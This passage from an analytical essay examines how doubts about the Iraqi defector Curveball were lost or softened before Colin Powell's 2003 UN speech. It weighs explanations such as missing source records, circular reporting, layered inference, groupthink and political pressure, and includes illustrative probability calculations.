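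Another operations officer, who was checking whether the speech might endanger sources, did remember Drumheller's concern. Drumheller had told him that the Germans themselves considered Curveball a "flake". The officer said he e-mailed a summary of this to another of McLaughlin's aides, for McLaughlin to see, but that aide did not remember it. The officer did not recall Drumheller deleting anything from the draft.

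On 3 February, two days before the speech, McLaughlin's assistant wrote to Drumheller that McLaughlin wanted the CIA's stations to check once more on Curveball's status and whereabouts. The assistant said they wanted no "unwelcome surprises", such as public statements by Curveball or press reports about his credibility, and asked what reaction to expect in Germany in the days after the speech. He asked mostly about the consequences of using Curveball, and much less about whether Curveball had told the truth.

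The group chief drafted Drumheller's reply of the same day, which followed much the same order. The two began with Curveball's whereabouts and his history of being uncooperative, then dealt with the Germans' permission and the danger to his family in Iraq. They wrote only afterward that the Germans "cannot vouch for the validity of the information" and feared he might not have had direct access to what he described. In the published text, they did not call him a possible fabricator or ask the CIA to take his claims out of the speech.

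According to Drumheller, the assistant told him that McLaughlin would speak to the analysts. McLaughlin remembered asking the responsible WINPAC analyst about Curveball in January or February and getting strong assurances that the reporting was credible. The operations officers' main complaint was that WINPAC trusted Curveball too much, so asking a WINPAC analyst was hardly an independent check.

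The specialist who had met Curveball in 2000 also saw the draft. On 4 February he e-mailed the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force and questioned all four human sources on the mobile laboratories. He described Curveball's hangover and asked how thoroughly anyone had vetted him. He wrote that he had asked for direct access a couple of months earlier and learned that Curveball's handlers were still trying to establish whether he "was who he said he was". He also noted that the Iraqi major in the speech was a known fabricator.

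The deputy chief replied that the war was going to happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He also wrote that they owed somebody a brief warning if the specialist honestly had reservations. The two met that evening, but the deputy chief could not remember passing the warning on. The specialist recalled him saying that it was too late to raise the matter.

The deputy chief later told the Senate committee that his remark about the war came from reading newspapers, and that he had probably been trying to calm his friend down. He saw nothing new in the e-mail, since the agency's managers had "heard it and heard it and heard it". A formal fabrication notice had existed since May 2002, but he took the comment about the major for hyperbole and assumed WINPAC would have known about any such notice.

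More evidence arrived after the speech, while there was still time to correct the record before the invasion. On 9 February UN inspectors visited the site where Curveball claimed to have worked and found that the wall was permanent. Two days later CIA operations officers wrote to Defense HUMINT that they were concerned nobody had vetted him. A Defense HUMINT manager told a subordinate he was "shocked" by the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. In a reply that went to the CIA by mistake, a Defense HUMINT official complained that the CIA was "up to their old tricks".

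### Two disputed conversations

Drumheller also said that he had warned McLaughlin and Tenet in person. Both men deny it.

Drumheller said he met McLaughlin the afternoon after he marked up the draft speech and told him that Curveball could be a fabricator. He recalled McLaughlin answering with words to the effect of "Oh my! I hope that's not true." The group chief remembered Drumheller describing the conversation shortly afterwards, and Pavitt also recalled hearing about it from him. Their recollections make it less likely that Drumheller invented the conversation after the war, but neither witnessed it.

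McLaughlin told the Commission that he remembered no such meeting and that Drumheller had never told him Curveball might be a fabricator. He said it was inconceivable that he would have left the material in the speech if anyone had raised reservations about it. His calendar showed a meeting with Drumheller on 28 January, but he said it was about something else, and a document from the time supports that account.

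McLaughlin also objected that if a German officer had called Curveball a possible fabricator in the autumn, somebody should have issued a formal notice immediately. He asked why nobody had spoken up in the spring of 2003 either, when the CIA was preparing its paper on the captured trailers. Both points are fair, because although the operations officers complained repeatedly about Curveball, the Commission's account contains no sign that they tried to have his reports withdrawn before the war.

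Drumheller and Tenet gave different accounts of their telephone call on the night before the speech. Drumheller said that Tenet called at about midnight for another foreign service's phone number, and that he told Tenet during the call that the German reporting "has problems". According to Drumheller, Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet agreed that he had called for the number, but said that he called in the early evening and that they did not discuss Curveball. He said he did not hear of concerns about Curveball until well after major combat had ended.

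After the Commission reported, Tenet called it "deeply disturbing" that the information had not reached him, according to The New York Sun's *CIA Questions Timing of Findings on Faulty Iraq Intelligence*. Powell's former chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, later alleged that someone had intentionally misled Powell. In ABC News' *Former CIA Chief Denies Accusations He Misled Powell Before Iraq Invasion*, Tenet called the idea that he would knowingly let Powell make a false statement "repugnant". Even if Tenet did not knowingly mislead Powell, he could have forgotten a vague remark made late at night.

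The Commission was confident that somebody had expressed doubts about Curveball to McLaughlin "in one way or another", but less sure that he had heard the full case. This seems the most likely reading, since McLaughlin himself remembered a passing reference to problems and presumably had some reason to ask the analyst for reassurance. For the call with Tenet, the only evidence is the two men's conflicting accounts.

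### Why the criticism softened

In *Case Study*, the Commission concluded that officers criticised Curveball more mildly in writing than in person, and that the criticism weakened further as it reached senior managers. The German's fear that Curveball was fabricating became "some doubts" in the group chief's e-mail and a possible downgrading in the assistant's memorandum.

The evidence for this weakening is imperfect, because most of the written warnings date from 2002 and 2003, while for the bluntest spoken ones the Commission relied largely on interviews from 2004 and 2005. By then the people interviewed knew that Curveball had lied, and they may have remembered their warnings as clearer than they were. The pattern also had exceptions, since the station's cable and the specialist's e-mail were both fairly blunt. Still, the WINPAC analyst, who had no obvious reason to make her opponent look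 good, agreed that the December argument was fierce, and the assistant's memorandum conveyed little of that.

The Commission did not fully explain why the warnings weakened. Part of the reason may be that an officer who puts an accusation in writing has to be able to defend it, and Drumheller's source had promised an official denial. The assistant was preparing to brief a busy superior who needed an answer, and had already decided whom to trust.

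Drumheller said he did not press harder in the autumn because he assumed the agencies had other reporting to support their judgment. He said he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". By his account, he learned otherwise only in late January, when he spoke to McLaughlin. Pavitt and Kappes also said they had not known before the war how heavily the agencies relied on Curveball. The people who had heard the worst about him therefore had little idea how much depended on him. Researchers have since tested groups of AI agents for this kind of gap. WINPAC's analysts knew how important Curveball was, but they discounted the doubts about him.

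Drumheller's assumption plausibly explains his calm in October, but it cannot explain his e-mail of 3 February, because by then, by his own account, he knew that the case for Iraq's biological weapons rested mainly on Curveball.

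## The first explanation: the sources were lost from view

Others besides Drumheller assumed that the agencies had more than Curveball. According to *Case Study*, people who helped settle the estimate's wording did not know how much its biological section depended on him, or that Defense HUMINT had already declared another source a fabricator. If they did not know, a senator reading the finished text had little chance of finding out.

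In this view, readers reasoned sensibly from what they had. They saw a firm judgment, stated with high confidence and with reference to several sources, and concluded that the agencies had good evidence. They lacked a source record, which is information attached to a claim about where it came from, what supports it and who has passed it on. That information was lost in several ways, some far more damaging than others.

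### Nobody owned the checking

Defense HUMINT saw itself as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether Curveball was believable. Its officials later told the Commission that they could not have validated him anyway, because the Germans would not let them meet him. Instead, they took the analysts' enthusiasm for his reports as validation of Curveball himself. The analysts were reading reports that an official collection agency had chosen to distribute, and could easily suppose that someone there had vetted him.

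The Germans were the obvious people to check Curveball's story, since they could question him directly. But the American specialist who examined him in 2000 doubted that the officer responsible for debriefing him was checking it carefully. The specialist told the Senate Intelligence Committee that this officer "had fallen in love with his asset" and believed the story completely, though he admitted that this was only his opinion.

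The CIA had a system for validating sources, but the Commission thought that it sometimes became an exercise in "checking the boxes". It also thought that both the CIA and Defense HUMINT rewarded officers mainly for how many sources they recruited. Neither agency had recruited Curveball, so the incentive did not apply to him directly, but it may help explain why people treated vetting as a formality.

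The lack of checking probably did more harm than any of the other problems. A complete and accurate source record for Curveball would have shown that nobody had checked him. Clearer labels could have revealed that gap, but somebody would still have had to check him.

### What "credible" meant

The agencies did describe Curveball in the estimate, calling him a defector "deemed credible". The Commission concluded that they apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, whereas an ordinary reader would think they had found the man himself trustworthy.

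The CIA had encouraged this misreading before. In a memorandum for the Secretary of Defense in September 2001, it described one source on the mobile laboratories as "credible" and another as "of undetermined reliability". Anyone who read both descriptions would conclude that the CIA had determined the first source's reliability, which it had not. Tenet, whose testimony a year later relied on Curveball, called him "a credible defector who worked in the program", although the technical plausibility of his account could not show that he had worked there.

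An Iraqi chemist claimed that Iraq had produced a single weapon that was nuclear, biological and chemical at once. Analysts recognised this as absurd and ignored it, but they accepted his claim that Iraq had stabilised the nerve agent VX, and they rated his reporting "moderately credible". An analyst who reviewed it after the war said that "half seems credible and half seems preposterous". Most people would take the preposterous half as a reason to distrust the rest, but the analysts missed that warning because they judged each statement separately rather than judging the witness. The agencies later declared him a fabricator too.

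The Commission accepted that policymakers might have believed Curveball even if the agencies had described him properly. But the policymakers would have known that no American had questioned him and that the Germans were having trouble with him.

### The design that "works"

One reason for calling Curveball credible was that American contractors had supposedly reproduced his laboratory. The memorandum that McLaughlin's assistant drafted on 20 December 2002 lists this as "Confirmation/replication of the described design by U.S. contractors (it works)". Replicating a design normally means building it and getting the same result, so a busy deputy director could well have thought that contractors had built the laboratory on a truck in America and grown harmless bacteria in it.

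In 2006 Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, asked what the contractors had built, who had done the work, whether there was a mock-up, and whether it had produced a biological agent or even a harmless substitute. He had an answer by August, and *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) summarised it as no replication at all.

The contractor was Battelle, a research company whose graphic artists had drawn some pictures, according to *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* (Leitenberg, 2006). As far as Leitenberg could establish, nobody built the equipment in the drawings or produced anything with it. CIA staff and the contractor had specified the equipment they thought such a vehicle would need, and the artists do not seem to have worked from a detailed description by Curveball.

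If Leitenberg is right, the exercise confirmed nothing about Curveball. American experts had worked out how they would put a germ factory on trucks, and the CIA then counted their work as support for Curveball's claim to have seen one. The drawings went to President Bush in a daily briefing. Powell later showed them to the Security Council as pictures based on the sources' descriptions, although Leitenberg says they came largely from the CIA's own idea of the vehicles.

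Leitenberg wrote that the drawings were "apparently" all that anyone prepared, and allowed that new information might prove him wrong. He did not say who had told him about Battelle's work. He also knew that another company, under a separate CIA contract, had begun building a physical mock-up of a truck-mounted plant in Maryland in September 2001. He thought it was almost certainly for training special forces who might have to capture such trucks, but he could not rule out that CIA officials found it reassuring.

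He called the use of the drawings a "deception", but he did not establish who had deceived whom. His other suggestion, that senior officials used careless and over-enthusiastic language among themselves, seems better supported. The habit continued after the war. In April 2005 McLaughlin wrote that an "independent laboratory" had judged Curveball's processes to be workable designs. Leitenberg doubted that any laboratory had taken part.

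### How one man became "multiple sources"

In the estimate, the agencies attributed the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". This was literally true, but they could have added a sentence explaining that about 100 reports came from Curveball and only one from each of the others. The CIA had done the same in July 2002, when it told senior officials that Iraq had mobile plants "according to defectors". There were three defectors, and Curveball had supplied nearly all the information.

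Even analysts sometimes had trouble counting sources. The CIA's human-source reports usually did not show whether a series came from the same person, so an analyst with five similar reports could not tell whether five people agreed or one person had repeated himself. In Curveball's case, the biological specialists knew that most of the reports were his, but even his information arrived by two routes. Defense HUMINT distributed 95 of his reports, and the CIA issued another five in 2000, after WINPAC analysts obtained the material at meetings with foreign officials.

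Sharing between countries made the problem worse. Suppose the Germans pass a report to a second service without naming the source, and the second service repeats it to the Americans. The Americans then seem to have two services confirming each other, although both rely on one man. *Case Study* calls this circular reporting, and the Commission thought such sharing helped explain why Western agencies seemed so united about Iraq's weapons. The Commission was warning about the practice in general and did not say that Curveball's own story had come back to Washington this way.

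The source who described plants on trucks and railway cars had not gathered the information himself, and the foreign service that supplied it would not say who had, because it feared leaks. Nothing public suggests that the information came from Curveball, but nobody could rule that out. The Americans treated the report as independent confirmation without knowing whose account it was.

A careful reader could have learned somewhat more from the body of the estimate. It cited a single "credible source" for Iraq's reason for making the plants mobile and attributed the figure of seven plants to one defector. It also included a claim that Iraqi scientists had tested the quality of the trucks' output at a vaccine institute in Amiriyah. The partly censored pages of the Senate committee's report suggest that this claim came from Curveball too, but a reader would not have guessed that a passage about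 a fixed site depended on the same man.

Few officials were likely to piece this together from a 90-page document, which was almost twice the usual length. The Commission suspected that people assumed so many pages must contain plenty of evidence and read no further than the key judgments.

### The fabricator who came back

The Iraqi National Congress had brought the Iraqi major forward. The officer who questioned him thought some of his information seemed accurate, but that he had embellished much of it and somebody had coached him. The report that the Defense Intelligence Agency distributed in March 2002 included none of these suspicions. It described him as a "first time reporter who is considered reliable" and noted that he had passed a lie-detector test.

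Defense HUMINT soon changed its mind. It broke off contact after four meetings, and in May it issued a fabrication notice, which warns other agencies that a source has made things up. The notice called some of the major's information "pure fabrication". The agency also learned that the lie-detector examiner had not fully explored some areas.

In July the National Intelligence Council's officer for the Middle East told a senior State Department official about the doubts. A council paper on the exile group's defectors is dated 10 July. On 13 July the CIA issued its statement about mobile plants "according to defectors", and the major was one of the three.

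This could happen because Defense HUMINT had issued a notice warning people about the man but had not recalled his report, which would have cancelled it, or attached the notice to it electronically. An analyst who opened the file that summer would have read that the source was reliable and had passed his test. To avoid the mistake, the analyst would have had to remember a separate message from May and realise that this report came from the same person, which was not always obvious from the text.

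Linking the two documents would have been an easy fix, but it might not have been enough. When the drafters annotated the estimate with its sources, they cited a May 2002 *Vanity Fair* article in which the major appeared as an unnamed defector. Someone reading that article would not have seen a warning attached to his intelligence report.

The meetings on Powell's speech were another missed opportunity. A Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the fabrication notice attended them on 2 and 3 February 2003. He did not object to the passage about the major, and later said he had not realised who the source was. The Commission blamed his agency for sending him unprepared.

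Using the major's account again was the easiest of these errors to prevent, and probably one of the least important. The CIA later concluded that sources connected to the exile group had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments. The estimate also included one other such source's story about a possible new nuclear site. If the drafters had left the major out, they would have lost an apparent confirmation of Curveball but kept nearly all the information about the trucks.

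### Repetition and short summaries

Most senior officials learned about Iraq from a stream of short articles long before they saw the estimate. The Commission read a selection from the President's Daily Brief and found the same faults as in the estimate, but worse. CIA analysts credited multiple sources for information that came mostly from one, and used the major's claims after the fabrication notice. The articles left little room for doubts, and some headlines were more alarming than the text below them.

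A president who reads about Iraqi germ trucks on several mornings will probably feel that the evidence is growing, even if every article relies on Curveball. Officials' questions led to more articles, because the CIA typically sent out its answers in the same format. One persistent official could therefore generate a series, and colleagues who saw it might think that something new was happening in Iraq.

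Analysts made a similar mistake with satellite pictures. From March 2002 they noticed an increase in suspicious truck traffic at Iraqi ammunition depots. But the United States had just expanded its coverage of suspected weapons sites, and its analysts were looking at depots nobody had photographed regularly before. The Commission thought at least some of the apparent increase in traffic might have come from taking more photographs.

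The effect of the daily articles is harder to measure, because the public cannot compare the articles with what officials believed before and after reading them. But the Commission suggested that officials who had seen months of confident briefings may have read the estimate's confidence levels as higher than the drafters intended.

Caveats were also missing from the key judgments, the summary at the front of the estimate. There the drafters put the chances that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme at "even", but they said only in the body that credible evidence was limited. The officers in charge told the Senate committee that they had left this out of the summary partly to save space, and one said she had expected people to read both. A State Department analyst thought that anyone who read only the summary would "absolutely" have been misled. Even odds can come from strong evidence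 on both sides or from hardly any evidence. In December 2001 the agencies had made clear that their evidence was weak by printing the words "quality of information" and "poor" on the same chart as the odds.

The National Intelligence Council had been preparing a public paper on Iraq's weapons since May 2002, separately from the secret estimate. When staff later tried to make the two texts agree, they also dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the key judgments, probably by accident.

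### Confidence built on confidence

The agencies' case that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons began with a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used for chemical shipments in the 1980s. Analysts now saw these trucks at about eleven sites and inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. They reasoned that so many movements meant the army already had the weapons, and that if it had them, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

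The Commission, like the Senate committee, called this kind of reasoning "layering". The argument depended on what was in the trucks, which might have been there to supply water or fight fires. After the war, American imagery specialists re-examined one of the most suspicious sites, using interviews in Iraq. They concluded that they had been looking at ordinary maintenance and supply work.

Layering also happened across subjects. Curveball's reports about biological weapons made the chemical weapons specialists more confident that Iraq had a chemical weapons programme. A senior analyst told the Commission that they had previously been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of one. They reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones.

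This was a reasonable inference, because a government hiding one forbidden programme is more likely to be hiding another. But the chemical judgment should then have been less certain than the biological one, and should have weakened whenever Curveball's story did. In the estimate, the agencies expressed "high confidence" in both, so a reader would have thought that two separate investigations had reached similar results. The agencies had also raised their figure for the supposed chemical stockpile from 10–100 tons to 100–500 tons.

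### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented figures to show how important it is for a reader to know where reports come from. Suppose someone starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that Iraq has mobile laboratories, and that a report of laboratories is three times as likely if they exist as if they do not.

Each independent report multiplies the odds by three. Four of them give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, so the odds become 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. If the four reports all repeat one account, the reader should multiply only once, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

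Next, suppose there is an even chance that the one source is a fabricator who would say the same either way. The result depends on how readily each kind of person would report laboratories. Let an honest witness do so 60% of the time if they exist and 20% of the time if they do not, through some misunderstanding. Let a fabricator do so 60% of the time in both cases. The chance of hearing the report is then:

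- If the laboratories exist: (0.5 × 60%) + (0.5 × 60%) = 60%
- If they do not exist: (0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 60%) = 40%

The report is now only 1.5 times as likely if the laboratories are real as if they are not, so the odds that they are real fall to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. If a fabricator were certain to tell the story, the chance of getting the report would be 80% with real laboratories and 60% without them, and the odds would fall to 4 to 3.

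On the first set of figures, learning that the man was honest would double the odds from 3 to 2 back to 3 to 1. Another ninety reports from him might change them very little. Comparing the reports for contradictions could help, since a liar has more chances to slip up in a hundred reports than in one. Curveball did slip up about the wall at his supposed workplace, but most of the analysts explained it away.

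To see the effect of layering, suppose each of the three steps in the argument about the tanker trucks has an 80% chance of being right if the step before it is right. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An analyst who treated the second conclusion as settled would put the third at 80%. The 51% is the chance that the whole argument holds. Its conclusion could be true even if the argument fails, because Iraq could have been making chemical weapons even if the trucks carried water.

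### What the analysts already knew

Missing source records explain the mistakes of the estimate's readers much better than those of the WINPAC analysts. The analysts knew that most of the reports came from Curveball, and they had read many of the warnings about him without changing their minds. The Commission therefore doubted that passing on more messages would be enough, and suggested that collectors and analysts talk to each other more.

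A deputy chief of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons told the Senate committee that when he arrived in the summer of 2002, analysts regarded the biological question as largely "wrapped up", so the task force concentrated on other weapons. He thought there was always a lot of ambiguity about the human sources, but he remembered the CIA's lead analyst on the subject as "a bull dog" in defending them.

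The CIA had not shown analysts at other agencies the messages about Curveball, and none of those agencies seriously disputed the estimate's biological section. Some of their analysts might have objected if they had seen fuller source records, which the intelligence agencies later tried to require. One at the State Department, for example, thought the case for mobile plants was weak without Curveball. Fuller records would probably have made less difference at WINPAC, where the analysts discounted the warnings because they already believed that Iraq was hiding a weapons programme.

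## The second and third explanations: shared belief and political pressure

Analysts at WINPAC and other agencies believed that Iraq was hiding weapons, as did the officers who collected intelligence and the managers who approved papers. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that this "collective presumption" had led them to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and to play down contrary evidence. Other critics blame the Bush administration, which wanted a case for war and made that plain to the people writing the assessments. These two explanations are hard to tell apart because an analyst who shared the administration's view would write much the same paper as one who was afraid to contradict it.

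### From hypothesis to presumption

In *Case Study*, the Commission called it reasonable for analysts to start out suspecting Iraq, because Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden its programmes from inspectors and had never accounted for all its old stocks. The agencies also had reason to hesitate before declaring Iraq harmless, because they had badly underestimated it before. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the 1991 war they found a nuclear programme much further along than any intelligence service had supposed.

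According to the Commission, this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began fitting the facts to it, and they wanted evidence that Iraq did not have weapons programmes before they would doubt that it did. WINPAC's nuclear analysts told the Commission that only specific information from a reliable and very well-placed human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The agencies were unlikely to get such information, because after 1998 they had no source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons. Yet they accepted, largely on the word of a man they had never questioned, that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme.

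US diplomacy may have encouraged this habit by requiring Iraq to prove it had disarmed, which was a defensible demand given Iraq's record. The Commission thought intelligence analysts should have used a more neutral standard, because their job was to find out what Iraq had.

The presumption also affected what the agencies looked for. The Senate committee found that their instructions to human-source collectors never focused on whether Iraq had banned weapons, only on how many it was making and where it kept them. Analysts and collectors assumed that sources who denied the programmes were lying or ignorant, and they valued those who described them. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review written for the CIA by four former intelligence officers, describes a WINPAC brief from about the time of the estimate. The brief set out in great detail what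 the agencies still needed to learn about Iraq's weapons, but nobody took these gaps as a reason to ask whether the programmes existed.

Even in a technical test, analysts could start from the conclusion they expected. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes were the same size and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but CIA analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. When the CIA had the tubes tested, it left out the Department of Energy, whose analysts were the government's nuclear experts. A CIA analyst explained to the Senate committee, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

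### The wall

The same habit of mind explains how analysts treated the wall across the trucks' supposed route at Curveball's workplace. Satellite pictures of the wall gave the agencies one of their best chances to test his story without meeting him or judging his character or his drinking.

Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool American satellites, when they could have concluded that Curveball had lied or had never seen trucks on that route. Iraq did have a long record of hiding things and planting false signs, which intelligence officers call "denial and deception". The rebuilding of part of the wall seemed to support the analysts' idea, but an ordinary wall could also have been rebuilt.

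Their explanation was possible, but it required Iraq to have built a fake barrier across a route that its own secret trucks needed, and to have removed and replaced it whenever a truck passed. Each of these extra claims should have made the whole story somewhat less likely. The analysts set the pictures aside because the rest of Curveball's account seemed plausible, so they were relying on untested claims to dismiss evidence against a claim that could be tested.

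The analysts treated other failed checks the same way, including the pictures that showed no mobile units at the civil engineer's site. A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker said that UN inspectors' years of unsuccessful searches for mobile plants "indicate they are well hidden". The Commission remarked that the analysts seemed never to have considered that the plants might not exist.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited the vaccine institute at Amiriyah, which the estimate had named as a site for producing germ agents. They found no evidence of weapons work. Analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience with Iraqi deception.

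### Why more reports could not correct the theory

Some searches for a hidden programme will fail even if it exists, so one failure should lower an analyst's confidence only slightly. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 75% chance that the mobile plants exist, or odds of 3 to 1. Each search has a one in five chance of finding a plant if they exist, and no chance if they don't. A failed search is then 80% likely if the plants exist and certain if they don't, so the analyst should multiply the odds by 0.8, which gives 2.4 to 1, or about 71%. After ten independent failures, the odds are about 1 to 3, and the probability is 24%.

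These figures are invented, and an analyst could fairly object that the searches were not independent. If Iraq was good enough at hiding trucks to defeat one search, it could probably defeat ten. That would slow the fall in confidence, but it couldn't turn the failures into evidence for the plants. A person's belief before a search has to equal the average of the beliefs he would hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

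P(plants) = P(plants | found) × P(found) + P(plants | not found) × P(not found)

In the example, the analyst sees a 15% chance of finding a plant, which would make him certain, and an 85% chance of finding nothing, which would lower his confidence to about 71%. Weighted by those chances, his average confidence after the search is 100% × 15% + 71% × 85%, or roughly the 75% he started with. If finding a plant would raise his confidence, finding nothing has to lower it, so an analyst whose confidence never falls, whatever he finds, isn't using the search to test his belief.

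For such an analyst, new reports can only strengthen the theory. He counts a report of germ trucks as confirmation and explains away a picture with no trucks as Iraqi concealment. His confidence grows as reports accumulate, even if most of them should have lowered it. The Commission said of the aluminium tubes that analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved". To avoid this, analysts would have had to decide before looking at the pictures what sort of picture would count against the theory.

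WINPAC's analysts also trusted Curveball partly because his story fitted what they already believed. He said that Iraq had moved its production onto trucks in 1995 to evade inspectors, which seemed logical. They then used his story as new evidence that Iraq had a biological programme, so in effect they counted their earlier opinion twice, first as a reason to believe him and again as part of what he had supposedly confirmed.

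### Whether this was groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term groupthink in 1972, after studying American foreign policy decisions such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The term describes what can go wrong in a close-knit group whose members want to agree. According to the *Summary of Irving Janis' Analysis of Foreign Policy Case Studies*, he thought the desire for agreement was useful up to a point, because it holds a group together, but harmful when members stop examining alternatives. E-International Relations quotes him describing the result as a weakening of "mental efficiency, reality testing, and moral judgement".

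The Senate committee used "groupthink" more loosely, to mean that each member of a group tries to fit his opinion to what he thinks is the consensus. It said that the people working on Iraq showed several of Janis's symptoms. They examined few alternatives, gathered information selectively, felt pressure to conform or keep quiet, and collectively made excuses for evidence that did not fit. The agencies had ways of challenging a consensus, such as "red teams" assigned to argue the other side, but the committee found that nobody had used them on Iraq's weapons. It thought the shared belief was so strong that nobody saw the need.

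In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2011) argues that the label "groupthink" is misleading because Janis's theory concerns small groups whose members meet face to face and prize harmony. The people who got Iraq wrong worked in many offices, and a good number of them had probably never met. They also disagreed openly. The State Department, the Department of Energy and the Air Force all recorded dissents in the estimate, and nobody at the December 2002 meeting on Curveball seems to have been trying to keep things friendly.

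BASIC (2018), a security policy research group, notes that Britain's Butler review also identified "group think". This finding probably supports Jervis's argument more than the committee's, because officials in London and Washington shared intelligence and assumptions but can hardly have formed one close-knit group.

Still, there was some pressure to conform inside WINPAC. Working-level analysts told the Commission that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus on Iraq and discouraged those that did not. WINPAC does not seem to have been unusual in this. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of its analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's whole analytical branch.

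Jervis also argues, more importantly, that the analysts' inference was sensible and more plausible at the time than the alternatives, and that their real mistake was to hold it with too much certainty. To get the answer right in 2002, an analyst would have had to believe that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons and then behaved for years as if he still had them, even though this did his country enormous harm. The Iraq Survey Group's later explanation was that Saddam wanted relief from sanctions but also wanted to look strong at home and abroad. The Commission criticised the analysts for not considering such a possibility, though it doubted that doing so would have changed their conclusion.

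I accept this explanation for the general belief, but it is a weaker defence of the judgment on mobile laboratories. It was reasonable to think that Iraq probably had some sort of biological programme. That did not make it reasonable to believe a particular asylum seeker's claims about seven plants, especially once pictures contradicted him. An analyst could have continued to suspect a programme without relying on his claims, and the estimate would then have resembled the cautious papers of 1999.

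### The case for political pressure

Some of the strongest criticism of the administration came from inside the agencies. Paul Pillar was the National Intelligence Council's officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005 and coordinated its assessments of Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) highlights his statement that no policymaker in the administration asked him for such an assessment until a year into the war. If so, the administration did not wait for the agencies' analysis before deciding what to do.

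Pillar set out his argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, the transcript of a public discussion in 2006. He said that officials had picked out raw reports that suited their case and used them in public without the analysts' judgment of their worth. He also thought that politics had affected the agencies' own work, but seldom through direct orders. Officials' questions determined what analysts worked on. Dozens of analysts, each writing about tubes, drones or germs, might choose slightly stronger words without noticing. Managers more readily approved drafts that suited the policy, because they wanted to avoid giving policymakers unwelcome papers.

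Three Democratic senators on the intelligence committee, John D. Rockefeller IV, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, made a similar case in their additional views to its 2004 report. They listed public statements that officials made before the estimate existed. On 19 September 2002, for example, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told a Senate committee that Saddam had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons "at this moment". The senators argued that such statements pushed analysts towards the same certainty, and that it was "no coincidence" that the estimate's errors all exaggerated the threat. The direction of the errors is weaker evidence of political pressure than it seems, because a shared belief in Iraqi weapons would also have led analysts to exaggerate the threat.

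They had better evidence about repeated questioning. Richard Kerr, who led the review for the CIA, had told *Vanity Fair* that officials kept asking for the same paper. The CIA's ombudsman, whose job included investigating complaints of political bias, told the committee that the administration's "hammering" was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Tenet confirmed that some of his staff had complained, and said he had told them to stop answering repeated questions when they had nothing new to add. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) had also judged that the pressure appeared "unusually intense".

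Five Republican senators replied that hard questions are part of the job. They reported that Kerr and his colleagues had told the committee that analysts were questioned much as they were on other important subjects, and that nobody had pushed them towards particular conclusions. Some CIA staff thought the administration had repeated its questions because the agency's first answers were poor. The Republicans also pointed out that the complaints were mainly about Iraq's supposed links to al-Qaida, a subject on which the analysts had not given way.

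Drumheller agreed with Pillar. He said in a 2006 television interview that the White House had already settled on war and was looking for intelligence to justify it. He was in a good position to see how the CIA treated inconvenient information, but his account of the Curveball dispute contains little direct evidence of White House pressure. Other CIA officers overruled his division or failed to pass on its warnings.

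In June 2008 the Senate committee finally published its comparison of officials' public statements with the intelligence. It found that officials had gone well beyond the intelligence in suggesting a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaida, but that their statements about biological weapons and mobile laboratories had broadly matched what the agencies were telling them. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados thought newly released documents tended to support the charge of politicisation. He pointed to a July 2002 draft of the CIA's public paper on Iraq's weapons, written before the secret estimate it supposedly summarised.

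The draft shows that the government was preparing its public case early, but not that anyone altered a judgment to suit it. The 2008 findings suggest that officials were mostly repeating the agencies' mistake about the mobile laboratories. However, the committee was comparing speeches with intelligence and did not examine how politics might have affected the intelligence itself.

### What the Commission found

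The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analytical judgment. Its staff questioned the analysts in detail, and all of them said they had reached their conclusions independently. The Commission also applied the CIA ombudsman's broader definition of politicisation, which includes officers skewing their work to please policymakers without being told to, and again found none. Many analysts said they could not see how they could have reached a different conclusion from the evidence they had.

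Pillar thought the Commission and the Senate committee had asked the wrong question. In his view, they had asked analysts whether anyone had directly pressured them, and "the answer they got, not surprisingly, was no". This is somewhat unfair to the Commission, which used a broader definition, but he had a point about the method. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, and few analysts would want to tell an official inquiry that they had slanted their work to please the White House. The Commission's mandate also kept it from examining the policymakers' side of the relationship.

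The Commission did record signs of the atmosphere Pillar described. An Energy Department analyst said that nobody had pressed his department to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not. The Commission believed that some analysts had expected their superiors to dislike a conclusion outside the consensus. It blamed this expectation mainly on poor management and ordinary bureaucratic habits, and less on the political climate.

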